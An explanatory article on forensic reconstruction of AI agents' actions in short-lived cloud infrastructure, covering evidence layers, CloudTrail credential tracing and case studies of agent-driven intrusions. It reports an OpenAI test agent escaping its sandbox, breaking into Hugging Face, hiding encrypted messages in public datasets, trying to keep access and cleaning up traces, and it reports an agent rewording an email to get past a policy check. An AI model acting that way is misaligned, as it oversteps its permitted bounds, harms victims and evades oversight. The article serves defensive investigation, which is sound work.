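# Reconstructing what an autonomous AI agent did in short-lived cloud infrastructure

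## What disappears in the cloud and what an investigator has left

Digital forensics means working out what happened on a computer from the traces left behind. Cloud forensics does the same for rented machines, storage and services that customers start and stop on demand in data centres run by a provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A growing part of the activity in the cloud comes from AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next step and other software carries it out. Agents often work in cloud environments that exist for only a few minutes, so finding out what an agent did depends heavily on which traces somebody happened to keep.

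Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its supplier records. At 02:14 the agent starts a container, and a few seconds later the cloud provider issues it a temporary credential, valid for fifteen minutes. The agent uses the credential to call a serverless function, which overwrites the bank details of 40 suppliers in the company's database. The container exits before 02:15. The provider reclaims the function's environment some minutes later, and the credential expires just before 02:30. At 09:00 an accounts clerk notices a payment to an unfamiliar bank. The database holds the new account numbers, but the container, the function's environment and the credential used to put them there are gone.

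A container is an isolated environment for running a program. It has its own files, which are normally deleted when it is removed, but it shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with every other container on the same host machine. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent runs code. It is often a container and sometimes a small virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. With a serverless function, the customer supplies only the code, and the provider runs it on demand on machines the customer cannot inspect. A temporary credential is an access key or token that expires, usually within minutes or hours, so that a stolen one soon stops working. Expiry does not erase what the provider logged about the key, but the investigator has to establish who held it while it was valid.

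The agent consists of a model, surrounding software and a set of tools, which are commands and services such as a web browser or a database client. The software sends the model instructions as text and reads the text it produces. When that text contains a tool call, which is a request to run a command or use a service, the software executes the request and returns the result to the model. The model can change a database only through this software, so its request, the software's execution of the request and the resulting change are separate events, which may leave traces on machines belonging to three different companies.

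### How long containers live

Containers commonly last less than a minute. Most published figures on container lifetimes concern Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system that starts, stops and restarts containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Datadog's 2025 *State of Containers and Serverless* found that almost two-thirds of Kubernetes containers ran for under ten minutes and about one-third for under one minute. Datadog, a monitoring company, measured its own customers' containers over two days and excluded any that were still reporting in the final hour, which skews the results towards short lifetimes.

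Container lifetimes were even shorter in the *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* (2025) from Sysdig, a security company. Among its customers, 74% of containers lasted five minutes or less and 60% lasted one minute or less. Most of the very short-lived containers had finished a small job, and errors explained only a fraction of the cases. Sysdig (2019) had put the share lasting under five minutes at half, up from 20% a year earlier.

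Dynatrace, a third supplier, covers only production systems, up to September 2024, in *Kubernetes in the wild* (2025). It reports on pods, the units in which Kubernetes groups one or more containers. The median pod for building software ran for 4 minutes, while the median pod for an application ran around the clock. Build pods accounted for less than 1% of all pod hours. These figures are compatible with the other suppliers' data because a cluster can run one web server all day and start a thousand brief jobs beside it. Nearly all containers can therefore be short-lived even when long-running ones account for nearly all the hours.

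All three companies sell container monitoring tools, and Sysdig uses its figure to argue that customers need real-time detection. None counts agents' sandboxes separately. A sandbox that an agent opens to run one script probably resembles the brief jobs, though a long coding session can keep one running for hours.

### The layers of evidence

Memory is the richest source of evidence and the first to disappear. While the container in the example runs, its memory contains the active programs, the open connections, unencrypted data and quite possibly the credential itself. This memory is on the host, so a customer who runs the host can copy it, but only the provider could copy the serverless function's memory. Once a process ends, the kernel gives its memory to other programs, which overwrite it. Defenders sometimes speed up this loss by automatically killing suspicious processes when an alarm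 goes off, which may stop the damage but also discards the memory. Sysdig (2026) reported that 140% more organisations did this than a year earlier. Engineers can save a container's memory and state in a checkpoint, but only while it is running.

The local disk holds the scripts an agent wrote, the files it downloaded and sometimes its working notes. A container writes these to a thin layer of storage on the host, and deleting the container removes that layer. Files on a separately attached volume survive. Whoever runs the host holds the disk. In a cluster, routine cleanup is the usual cause of data loss. By default, Kubernetes keeps at most one dead container per pod on a machine, according to *Operational Memory Architecture for Kubernetes* (2026), a paper about how clusters lose evidence of their failures.

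Kubernetes also keeps a brief note on how the last container in a pod ended, giving the reason, the exit code and the start and finish times. Each new termination overwrites the previous note, and the cluster's event messages last an hour at most. When a container keeps crashing and restarting, an investigator may have as little as 15 seconds to read one note before the next replaces it. A sequel with the same main title, *Operational Memory Architecture for Kubernetes* (2026), tested two more gaps. In the first test, a debugging container attached to a running pod ran for ten seconds, and the standard description of the pod afterwards had no entry for how that container ended. In the second, a pod ran for six seconds under a monitoring system that took a sample every 15 seconds. The pod fell between two samples and left no measurements. A six-second pod would overlap a sampling moment about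 40% of the time, so the paper goes too far in treating that result as inevitable for any pod that runs for less than the sampling interval.

Host kernel events are more durable, provided someone planned to collect them. A program in a container has to make a request to the host's kernel whenever it opens a file, starts another program or connects to the network. A sensor on the host can copy these requests as they occur and send them to another machine. Falco, an open-source tool that Sysdig originally developed, works this way. The host's operator holds the record, and for a serverless function that is again the provider. Records most often have gaps because nobody installed a sensor. Overloaded sensors also drop events, and events stored only on the host are lost when the host disappears. In the supplier case, such a record would show a program starting at 02:14 and opening a connection,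 but not the bank details.

Network records show which address sent how much data to which other address, and when. Some organisations also log name lookups, or route traffic through a proxy that logs each web request. The customer has these records if it turned them on, and the party at the other end of a connection may have a matching set. Encryption normally hides the contents of the traffic. The logs expire, and addresses are reused. The container's internal address at 02:14 may belong to an unrelated container at 02:20, so without a history of address assignments, an investigator can link an accurate network record to the wrong program.

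An audit log is a cloud provider's or cluster's record of requests to its management interfaces. In the supplier case, it would probably record the issue of the credential and the start of the container. It might also record the call to the function, in more or less detail, depending on the provider and the customer's settings. Commands run inside the container do not appear because they do not pass through the management interfaces. The cloud provider writes its own log and gives the customer access or a copy, but a customer that runs its own cluster has to store the cluster's log. Entries disappear at the end of the retention period, or earlier if an intruder gains enough rights to delete the customer's copy.

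Application logs contain what a program's developers chose to record, and the company running the application usually holds them. A program in a container typically prints its log lines, the host stores them in a file, and a collector forwards them to central storage. Any lines the collector has not yet picked up are lost when the pod is deleted. Often, though, the program never logged the useful information at all. The company can recover the 40 old account numbers if its database was already keeping a change history or had a backup before the agent ran.

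An investigator may also have the transcript, the stored sequence of an agent's inputs, visible reasoning, tool calls and tool results. The operator of the surrounding software normally has it, the model's provider may have the text that passed through its service, and the supplier of a tool has only the part involving that tool. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) warns that there may be no single party with the complete trace, and that people routinely copy an agent's output into emails and reports, which removes the details of how the agent produced it. Deletion policies destroy transcripts, and a transcript stored inside a sandbox is lost when the sandbox ends. In long runs the software may also replace earlier steps with a summary to fit the model's limited input, and sometimes only the summary is saved. Even a complete transcript doesn't record what happens inside a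 tool call. If the agent runs a script that starts twenty other programs, the transcript has only the command that ran the script and whatever the script printed.

### What investigators knew before agents

A human intruder using the same container, credential and function would leave the same gaps in the evidence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogued such problems in a June 2014 draft. The final version, *NIST Cloud Computing Forensic Science Challenges* (IR 8006; Herman, Iorga and colleagues, 2020), lists 62 challenges in nine categories, ranging from system architecture to law and training.

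In ordinary forensic procedure, an examiner carefully duplicates each item of potential evidence, computes a hash (a short fingerprint of the data) to check the copy, and documents the work so that another examiner can repeat it. NIST's IR 8006 lists these steps in an extract reprinted in ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment*. The procedure assumes that the evidence can be copied, but in the cloud, investigators may be unable to copy all of it, or may have to recover deleted data from storage that many customers share. They must also reconcile timestamps from different machines, compare records across providers, and work with credentials that do not correspond neatly to physical people. NIST lists all of these problems, and they can arise without an AI agent.

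Part of the problem is that providers can save money by keeping fewer records. Martin Herman, who led the NIST work, told Nextgov (*NIST Calls for Standards to Improve Forensic Capabilities in the Cloud*, 2020) that providers with better records, and staff who understood them, might have to search and process those records for others. That work takes staff time and computing power.

NIST later turned its list into a planning tool. *NIST Cloud Computing Forensic Reference Architecture* (SP 800-201; Herman, Iorga and colleagues, 2024) sets the 62 challenges against 347 functions that a cloud system can have. The resulting table has 21,514 cells, each recording whether overcoming a particular challenge would make it easier to investigate a particular function. The group deliberately limited the number of yeses, mostly by matching technical problems only with technical functions. Improvements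 such as better training would help with nearly everything, so counting them all would have made the table useless as a guide. The purpose is forensic readiness, by which NIST (2024) means the ability to collect evidence quickly, effectively and at minimal cost because someone dealt with the known obstacles in advance.

Agents make attribution harder because an investigator must connect a credential to the agent that used it, then connect that agent to the person who set it to work. People were already scarce in these records. Sysdig found that human users made up just 2.8% of managed identities in cloud environments. Agents also make events harder to repeat. Models usually pick among likely continuations partly at random, so the same agent with the same instructions may take different steps on a second run. A rerun can show that an agent is capable of overwriting bank details, but it can't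 establish that this is how the details changed at 02:14.

### Five questions for every case

The investigations of 2025 and 2026 differ in scale, the kind of agent and who carried them out, but the same five questions apply to all of them.

1. What did the agent do? "It called a function" is a start. A useful answer includes the inputs, the result and what changed in the world.

2. In what order? Clocks on different machines disagree, although logic can sometimes settle the matter, since nobody can use a credential before the provider issues it. The order can also change the meaning of an action. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that looks up customer records and then sends an email. The log omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier email, that the agent rewrote the text and that a human approved the second version. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from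 a way round the rules.

3. Which agent acted, and under whose authority? One agent may delegate a task to another, which uses a third party's add-on, which calls an outside service. A log at the far end often identifies only the last caller.

4. Is the record intact? Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels. At the bottom, anyone with access can change entries unnoticed. An append-only log prevents deletion and reordering. A hash-chained log links each entry to the one before by a fingerprint, so that an alteration breaks the chain. At the top are digital signatures, which an outsider can check without relying on the original system. Signing a log after an incident protects it from then on and proves nothing about the hours before. Nor does a signature show that the system wrote down everything that happened.

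5. Why did the agent do it? Here the investigator leans mainly on the transcript. The visible reasoning in it is evidence of a peculiar kind, because a model can produce a plausible explanation that does not match what actually determined its output.

*Auditable Agents* has five questions of its own, which overlap with these except that Nian and colleagues ask whether the agent complied with policy, not why it acted. They set aside the model's internal states and use actions such as tool calls, file operations and approvals as their unit of analysis. This is sensible for an auditor who needs a verdict. After an incident, however, people also need to know why the agent acted, because an agent that misread its instructions needs a different repair from one that obeyed instructions planted by an outsider.

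### Coverage and fidelity

The first question is the easiest to measure. Nian and colleagues split it into two quantities, which they call action coverage rate and record fidelity. Both concern only relevant actions, and the system's operator must decide beforehand which actions are relevant.

Action coverage = relevant actions with at least one recorded detail ÷ all relevant actions

Record fidelity = the average, over the actions that do appear, of (needed details that survive ÷ needed details)

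Suppose the supplier agent took 20 relevant actions that night and 19 of them appear in the log. Coverage is 19 ÷ 20, or 95%. To reconstruct an action, the investigator needs five details: the tool, the inputs, the result, the time and the caller. Three entries have all five, and the other 16 have only the tool and the time, or 40% of the details. Fidelity is therefore (3 × 1 + 16 × 0.4) ÷ 19, or about 49%. If the call that overwrote the bank details is among the 16 incomplete entries, the investigator knows that a function ran at 02:14 but not which suppliers it affected.

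Either number can mislead on its own. Deleting the 16 thin entries from this log would raise fidelity to 100% but lower coverage to 15%. Both measures also give every action the same weight, so a log can score well and still be useless for reconstructing the one action that did the harm. Nian and colleagues prove that if every entry lacks a detail on which a rule depends, no number of entries can settle whether the agent broke that rule. For example, a log with no field for approvals cannot show whether a human approved the change.

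Better records need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues cite tests of Aegis, a tool that intercepts each call the model requests, checks it before it runs, and stores the full inputs and output in a signed, hash-chained record. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. It recorded the immediate caller but not the full chain of delegation behind it. Nian and colleagues built Aegis themselves, have not yet fully audited a deployed system, and give no guidance on how much coverage is enough.

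Coverage is also hard to measure after an incident because nobody knows how many actions the agent took. Researchers running a test can count them, but an investigator has only the surviving records and has to estimate what is missing by comparing one layer with another. If the audit log contains 19 calls from the agent and the transcript accounts for 17 of them, at least two are missing from the transcript, and there may be others that neither record captured.

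## An AI-run intrusion read from AWS audit logs

Elastic Security Labs' *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* uses CloudTrail, the audit log of Amazon Web Services (AWS), to follow one intrusion through eight AWS identities in four accounts over 16 days. An account is a separately administered area of the cloud, and one company may have hundreds. An identity is a user or role that can make requests in an account. The title refers to a burst of API calls, which are requests from a program to a service. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, also published two detection rules and a list of traces that other companies can search for.

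The intrusion involved CyberStrikeAI, a platform on which AI agents carry out penetration tests (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses). The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought the platform in late September 2026 and withdrew it two months later because attackers were using it. GitHub users had made more than 1,300 copies before then, and some are still available, so identifying CyberStrikeAI is little help in working out who was behind an attack. Its developers also advertised that it linked planning, execution and human oversight in one workspace and kept evidence for replay. A server the attacker controls may well hold a detailed account of such an intrusion, while the victim has to work from CloudTrail, AWS's audit log.

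### What CloudTrail records and what it leaves out

When a program sends a request to an AWS service, the service checks whether the caller has permission, then carries out or rejects the request, and CloudTrail records the event. The fields listed in AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* include the identity that made the request, the service, the requested action and the Region (the group of data centres that handled it). Other fields give the time, the caller's network address, the request's parameters and parts of the response. The "user agent" field names the software that made the request, but the caller supplies that name and can change it.

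The logs also record refused requests, with an error code, so an investigator can see what an intruder tried and failed to do. An intruder can still do harm despite many refusals. eSecurity Planet's *AntiFox-Linked AWS Attacks Access Secrets Despite Blocked API Calls* (2026) describes attackers who obtained production secrets, such as passwords and keys, even though AWS blocked other calls they made.

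CloudTrail records management events by default, including starting a server, changing permissions and issuing a credential. It records data events, which involve using existing resources, only if the customer selects them, and AWS charges extra for this. Examples are reading or deleting a stored object and running a serverless function. If the company in the supplier example had used AWS with the default settings, CloudTrail would have recorded the issue of the credential at 02:14 but not the function call that overwrote the bank details. With data events switched on, CloudTrail would also have recorded the function and its caller. The function's inputs, including the 40 new account numbers, would still be missing.

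The gap is similar for language models. AWS customers run them through Bedrock, and CloudTrail can show that an identity called a model, but the prompts and answers go into a separate model invocation log, which is off by default. In an example that AWS uses to teach incident response, an attacker exploits a flaw in a web application to steal a server's temporary credential, then uses it to reach Bedrock in another Region. The security team notices failed permission requests in one Region, sign-ins without a second authentication factor, and unusual model calls in the other Region. CloudTrail would let the team connect these events, but only the invocation log could show what the attacker asked the models to do. If the attacker was running an agent on them, that log would contain much of the agent's transcript.

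CloudTrail is also slow compared with an agent. AWS delivers log files an average of about five minutes after a call and does not guarantee that time. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) reports a Microsoft investigation into another intrusion involving CyberStrikeAI, on an internet provider's Linux servers. The attacker was querying subscriber records about seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft recovered. At that pace, an alarm based on CloudTrail would leave a defender about two minutes to act before the attacker reached the records. The delay matters less for later reconstruction, but responders deciding which credentials to revoke lack the last few minutes of the record.

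CloudTrail is comparatively good at showing whether its logs are intact. A customer can have it issue a signed, hash-chained digest every hour, which reveals whether a delivered log file was later changed or deleted. An intruder with enough permissions can stop delivery to the customer's storage, but CloudTrail records that request as a management event. The digest can't recover data events that the customer never chose to log.

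### Following one temporary credential

In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a program can borrow. The program sends an AssumeRole request and receives a temporary credential. An investigator who finds a suspicious call made with such a credential can work backwards from that call.

1. Start with the suspicious call. In the example that AWS gives, the identity field contains the account number, the role and a session name. It also has a place for the access key ID, which is the non-secret part of the credential.

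2. Search for the AssumeRole record whose response contains the same access key ID. That record shows when AWS issued the credential and who asked for it. The session name is there as well, but the caller made it up, so it is only as informative as the caller chose to make it.

3. Check whether the caller was also using a temporary credential. If so, take that credential's access key ID and repeat the search, until the trail reaches a user, an AWS service or a login from outside AWS.

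4. Search forwards from each AssumeRole record for every other call made with the credential it issued. These may include calls that looked harmless on their own.

Activity can be harder to trace when it crosses from one account to another. AWS says that investigators can trace a role session that began with an outside login to the outside user, whereas they can trace an ordinary AssumeRole request to an AWS service or the original user's account. The second account's log may then contain an account number and an opaque identifier, and the investigator needs the first account's log to identify the user. With four accounts, as in Elastic's case, the investigator may need four sets of logs, possibly from four different administrators.

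Stolen credentials also make it hard to identify the attacker, because the logs trace activity to the machine or user that originally received the credential. The AssumeRole record can't show that somebody copied the key afterwards. Often the only sign in CloudTrail that someone else is using it is a sudden change of network address or user agent under the same access key ID.

The method also depends on each agent having its own credential. Suppose the supplier company starts two agents that night, one to match invoices and one to tidy up contact details. The program that launches them requests a single credential and gives it to both. The company has switched on data events for its functions, and CloudTrail contains these invented entries:

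| Time (UTC) | Request | Role in use | Session name | Access key ID | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:14:07 | AssumeRole | launcher | main | K0 | AWS issues K1 for the role "agent" |
| 02:14:09 | List functions | agent | worker | K1 | Allowed |
| 02:14:09 | Read a password | agent | worker | K1 | Allowed |
| 02:14:11 | AssumeRole | agent | worker | K1 | AWS issues K2 for the role "ledger" |
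| 02:14:12 | Run "update-suppliers" | ledger | worker | K2 | Allowed |

The last call used K2, which somebody holding K1 had requested a second earlier. Both agents held K1, so it doesn't identify which of them requested K2. If the two agents run on the same host, they also share a network address, and the investigator can't tell them apart from CloudTrail.

Giving each agent its own key would separate their calls into two groups. But if both sessions were named "worker", CloudTrail wouldn't show which group belonged to the invoice agent, and the company would need the launcher's log to find out. Shared session names are common because software often sets them automatically. Lambda, AWS's service for running functions, uses the function's name as the session name for every run.

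AWS offers a more durable label called the source identity. The launcher makes one AssumeRole request per agent and attaches a value to each, say "run-4471" for the invoice agent and "run-4472" for the contacts agent. AWS then adds the value to the record of every call made in that session. If the agent uses its credential to assume another role, the value carries over to the new session, and the agent cannot change it. The end of the log might now look like this:

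| Time (UTC) | Request | Role in use | Access key ID | Source identity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:14:11 | AssumeRole | agent | K3 | run-4472 | AWS issues K4 for the role "ledger" |
| 02:14:12 | Run "update-suppliers" | ledger | K4 | run-4472 | Allowed |

The investigator can see from the last line that the contacts agent changed the bank details, without following K4 back to K3. Red Canary, a security company, demonstrated the same thing with a person who moved through several roles before making a final API call. The source identity was still in the last record, so the analysts could find the original user without relying on access keys.

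Before adding the label, a company must update its roles' trust policies, which set out who may assume each role. AWS warns that every role connected to an outside login system must explicitly permit a source identity, or the AssumeRole request will fail. A company that adds the label first will therefore lock out its own agents. If the launcher keeps giving two agents the same credential, both agents' calls will carry the same label. And if an intruder steals the contacts agent's key, the intruder's calls will also appear under "run-4472".

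### Connecting the identities

CloudTrail has no field that marks two identities as belonging to the same attacker, so an analyst has to find something that connects them before treating eight identities in four accounts as one intrusion. The strongest connection is a chain of AssumeRole records, which shows that each identity obtained the credentials for the next. Without such a chain, the analyst has to rely on shared network addresses, user agents, names or habits.

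Network addresses are becoming much less useful for linking an attacker's actions. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a campaign that used ARTEX, another AI attack framework, between late October and mid-November 2026. Almost every request came through a different proxy, a machine that passes on other people's traffic, and one victim received requests from more than 220 addresses. McCarthy and Ramati, who work for the cloud security company Wiz, still connected activity at more than a dozen organisations. They used an unusual version of the AWS library for Python, overlaps between the groups of proxies, and a task number that kept rising from one victim to the next. They were more confident in some of these connections than in others.

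The task number also helps establish order. If one victim's log contains task 310 and another's contains task 325, the framework probably created task 310 first, even if the two victims' clocks don't match. It may still have run the tasks in a different order or at the same time.

### The order of 56 calls

In AWS's published examples, CloudTrail timestamps events to the whole second. According to AWS, the timestamp comes from the host that served the request and marks when the request was completed. A slow request can therefore have a later timestamp than a quick one that began after it. Different services run on different hosts, whose clocks agree closely but not perfectly. AWS also does not guarantee that the entries in a CloudTrail log file are in order.

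Elastic's figure of 141 milliseconds must come from a finer clock than the one in those examples, which records only whole seconds. What the figure measures depends on which clock that was. A sensor on the machine that sent the calls, or the attack platform's own log, would time the calls themselves. Monitoring software also stamps each record when it arrives, often to the millisecond. But CloudTrail delivers records in batches some minutes after the event, so records covering several minutes of activity could arrive in a fraction of a second. In that case, 141 milliseconds would be the time taken to load the log. Anyone repeating the analysis can check the figure against the CloudTrail timestamps. If all 56 records have the same second, the calls finished within about a second of one another, regardless of what the finer clock shows.

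If the 56 calls really took 141 milliseconds, they were about 2.5 milliseconds apart on average, and most or all of them would look simultaneous in a log with whole-second timestamps. The calls could have occurred in roughly 7 × 10^74 different orders, and the timestamps would do little to narrow down the order.

An investigator can rule out more orderings by logic. A credential must be issued before it is used. Similarly, if an identity gained permission to read a secret and successfully read it in the same second, the permission came first. The order hardly matters in a burst that only lists servers, users and storage, because no call changes the result of another. It would matter a great deal if the burst included deletions, since the investigator would want to know whether the intruder read a file before deleting it.

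A company investigating its own agent can better determine the order of events by using AWS request IDs. AWS gives each request an ID, returns it to the caller and includes it in the CloudTrail record. If the agent's software saves these IDs with the tool results, an investigator can match each CloudTrail entry to a step in the transcript and use the transcript's order. The victim of an outside attack has no such transcript unless someone finds the attacker's server.

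### Whether speed shows that an AI was acting

A short script can make 56 calls in 141 milliseconds, which is too fast for a person at a keyboard. The calls averaged one every 2.5 milliseconds, and AWS usually takes longer than that to answer, so the sender almost certainly made many calls at once without waiting for each reply. That rules out a model that read each result before choosing the next call. Tests of Aegis cited by Nian and colleagues indicate that models typically take at least a second to respond. If an agent was behind the burst, it most likely made one decision, to run a piece of code or a set of parallel tool calls, and ordinary software sent the individual calls.

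AWS's measurement of a very fast agent fits this reading. Faisal (2026), in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, describes a decoy server that AWS filled with fake tools. A visitor asked for the list of tools and, within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions, chose the one that returned cloud credentials. Elastic's burst took less than half that time. The visitor then took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, or about one every eight seconds, which is a plausible pace for a model that reads each result. The quick choice of tool is weaker evidence of a model than it looks, because a script that searched the descriptions for "credential" could have made it even sooner.

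Other agents can be slow. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) describes attacks on East Asian universities with Cairn, an open-source framework that coordinates several AI agents. One unsuccessful attempt consisted of 148 actions over 16 hours, an average of one every six and a half minutes. A person could easily have matched that pace, so a speed threshold would have missed the attempt. In another, Cairn tried more than 30,000 combinations of login details over more than six hours. A speed threshold could not have distinguished this from the simple scripts that attackers have long used for the same task.

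Elastic's standing detection rules reflect the same difficulty. One of them, *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource*, raises an alert when one identity makes more than five different kinds of discovery call from the command line within ten seconds. Elastic rates the alert as low severity, with a risk score of 21 out of 100, and lists inventory scripts, monitoring systems, deployment tools and security scanners among the harmless causes. Any of these may list everything in an account as fast as AWS allows, several times a day. The alert is still useful because most stolen credentials belong to users or programs that do not normally behave like an inventory tool. A burst of calls shows that the holder of the credentials is behaving unusually, but not whether the holder is a model.

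The pattern between bursts is more revealing. A fixed script that meets an unexpected error usually stops or repeats itself, while an agent can read the error and try something else. Microsoft saw this pattern at the internet provider, where the attacker responded to blocked outgoing connections by building a relay inside the network within minutes. The compromised machines were also communicating with an address that hosted a CyberStrikeAI console at the time. According to ThreatRoundup, Microsoft concluded only that AI had assisted parts of the operation, and said the evidence did not establish full autonomy. A skilled person using a model to rewrite failed commands would produce much the same pattern. Microsoft saw similar task numbers and command styles in seven more intrusions but could not tie them to a single console or operator.

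Names and labels are the easiest clues to find. The agents in McCarthy and Ramati's cases put words such as "pentest" and "recon", often followed by a rising task number, in their user agents and in the names of things they created, all of which can appear in CloudTrail. These labels are good evidence that a particular framework was running, since few human intruders would label their activity this way, but they are not conclusive because a human intruder can copy them. Their absence means little, since an operator can remove them. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, likewise found that agents left distinctive traces while using standard tools.

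Sysdig relied on the attacker's code for evidence of AI use in another AWS intrusion, in which the attacker gained administrator rights in under ten minutes. The attacker had inserted new code into an existing serverless function, and HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* reports that its comments and error handling resembled a model's output. According to Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes*, the researchers also found hallucinations, which are details that a model invents. Human programmers seldom invent such details, so hallucinations are better evidence of a model than speed is. But they show only that a model wrote the code, and a person may have read it, pasted it in and chosen every step. CloudTrail alone would not have revealed these clues, because it records that somebody changed a function's code but not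 the code itself.

Elastic calls its case an "AI-run" intrusion, a stronger claim than Microsoft was prepared to make about the internet provider. The claim requires evidence that a model chose the steps, and the 56 calls cannot provide it. Amazon's researchers had that evidence in the Cairn investigation because they found the attacker's console open to the public on September 10, 2026, with the earlier prompts still on it. The operator had entered the universities' addresses and asked Cairn to gain command access to their systems. According to Amazon's CJ Moses, the agents then planned and adjusted the attack without the operator choosing each step.

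## How Hugging Face rebuilt 17,600 actions from a recovered log

Investigators at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public, also obtained a record from the attacker's side. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the company's production systems. While shutting it out, staff recovered part of its log from an outside sandbox it had been using as a base. They matched the log against their own records and reconstructed about 17,600 actions. This work produced two accounts: Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a first notice dated 16 July, and Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline dated 27 July.

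### What happened between 9 and 13 July

The agent belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such work and had switched off the safety classifiers it uses in its products. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the timeline's summary, in which Hugging Face infers that the agent expected to find the benchmark's solutions on Hugging Face's platform and tried to steal them.

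The test environment was supposed to have no internet access beyond a proxy for fetching software packages. The agent escaped through a previously unknown flaw in that proxy and took over a code-testing service that somebody had left open to the public on machines rented from Modal, a cloud company. By 04:01 UTC on 9 July, it was running commands there with full administrator rights. Hugging Face calls this service the launchpad because the agent ran the rest of the campaign from it.

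The agent entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday, 11 July, through two flaws in the software that processes uploaded datasets. One let it read files on the processing machine, and the other let it run code there. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, gives times for what followed. The agent took control of a host machine at 19:53, connected it to Hugging Face's private network at 21:23, and used a stolen credential with administrator rights over several clusters at 22:43. Hugging Face cut off the agent's network access on 13 July, and the last recovered action is from 14:14 UTC that day.

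Hugging Face was the main victim. The agent read an internal database, took credentials and gained write access to some of the company's source code. The only customer content it reached was five datasets and records of searches on the dataset server. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI also counted four accounts on four public services that its models had got into. The timeline describes a single agent, but Redwood Research later counted about 700 taking part.

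### From log entries to a timeline

The launchpad had no direct network path to Hugging Face's clusters, so the agent sent instructions and collected results through the company's public interfaces. This was slow, but it helped the investigators because many actions left traces both on the launchpad and at Hugging Face.

The daily counts that noze gives add up to 17,613, the same total as on Hugging Face's replay page, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*.

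| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July (from 02:28 UTC) | 3,779 | Escaping the test environment and setting up communications |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in, and searching for information about itself |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through clusters and the network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials and reaching source code |
| 13 July (to 14:14 UTC) | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

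About 44% of the actions took place on 11 July, at an average of one every 11 seconds, compared with one every 22 seconds over the whole campaign. Because hundreds of agents were involved, these averages don't show how fast any one of them worked.

Many entries were unreadable at first. The agent had compressed its data, scrambled it with a key and split it into pieces, which it left on public websites and in public datasets. To read a message, the investigators had to reassemble the pieces, unscramble them and decompress the result. The key had leaked into the logs, according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a software company's summary of the timeline. Once the team had the key, it found four times as many exposed passwords, tokens and other secrets as a plain text search had. Revoking only the credentials found by the text search would have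 left three-quarters of the known ones working. Hugging Face avoided this by replacing credentials more widely as a precaution. It deciphered most but not all of the messages, so the full list may be longer.

The investigators then grouped the 17,613 actions into about 6,280 clusters, averaging just under three actions each, and arranged the campaign in nine phases. Grouping the actions helps because most of them failed. An agent that meets a blocked connection may try a dozen variations within minutes, and an analyst can understand these more easily as one episode. The team also built an interface for browsing the actions and decoded payloads together.

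Hugging Face then linked the launchpad's log entries to shell commands and to submissions to the code-testing service, and compared them with its own logs from the dataset-processing machines, the pods and the platform's API. Suppose the launchpad's log shows the agent uploading a dataset at 20:10 with a command hidden in its settings. The API log should show an upload at about the same time, and a processing machine's log should show a job that opened the dataset. The command's output should then appear in another API request or in one of the public datasets the agent used as a mailbox. If all of these records agree, the investigator knows what the agent asked for, whether it worked and what it got back.

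A launchpad entry with no matching event at Hugging Face may be a command that failed before it got there, or one that Hugging Face's systems did not log. An event at Hugging Face with no launchpad entry points to a gap in the recovered log, unless somebody else caused the event.

Matching also helps to separate real damage from what the first notice called "decoy activity", a term that implies the attacker laid false trails on purpose. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a separate post-mortem on the incident, thinks the agent produced this misleading evidence unintentionally, as he explains in an article for SANS, a security training institute. The log was full of the agent's monologues and of benchmark code that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Lee's explanation fits an agent working on an exploitation test, which would naturally carry attack code. An investigator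 can dismiss a monologue about an attack if no system shows any effect of it, but a suspicious file on a production machine is harder to dismiss. Lee reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because the team could not tell the stray benchmark code from real rootkits.

The monologues are also better evidence of an AI attacker than the speed of the actions, because a conventional attack script would not normally print reasoning about what to do.

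### How complete and reliable the log was

Hugging Face recovered only "some of the agent logs" from the launchpad, so 17,613 counts only the actions in the surviving logs, and the share of the agent's actions it covers is unknown. The first notice mentions a log of more than 17,000 events but also "tens of thousands of automated actions". Taken literally, that means at least 20,000 actions, which would put coverage at about 88% at most, but the phrase may be loose wording. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes agent behaviour that earlier accounts had missed and that investigators later found using public data.

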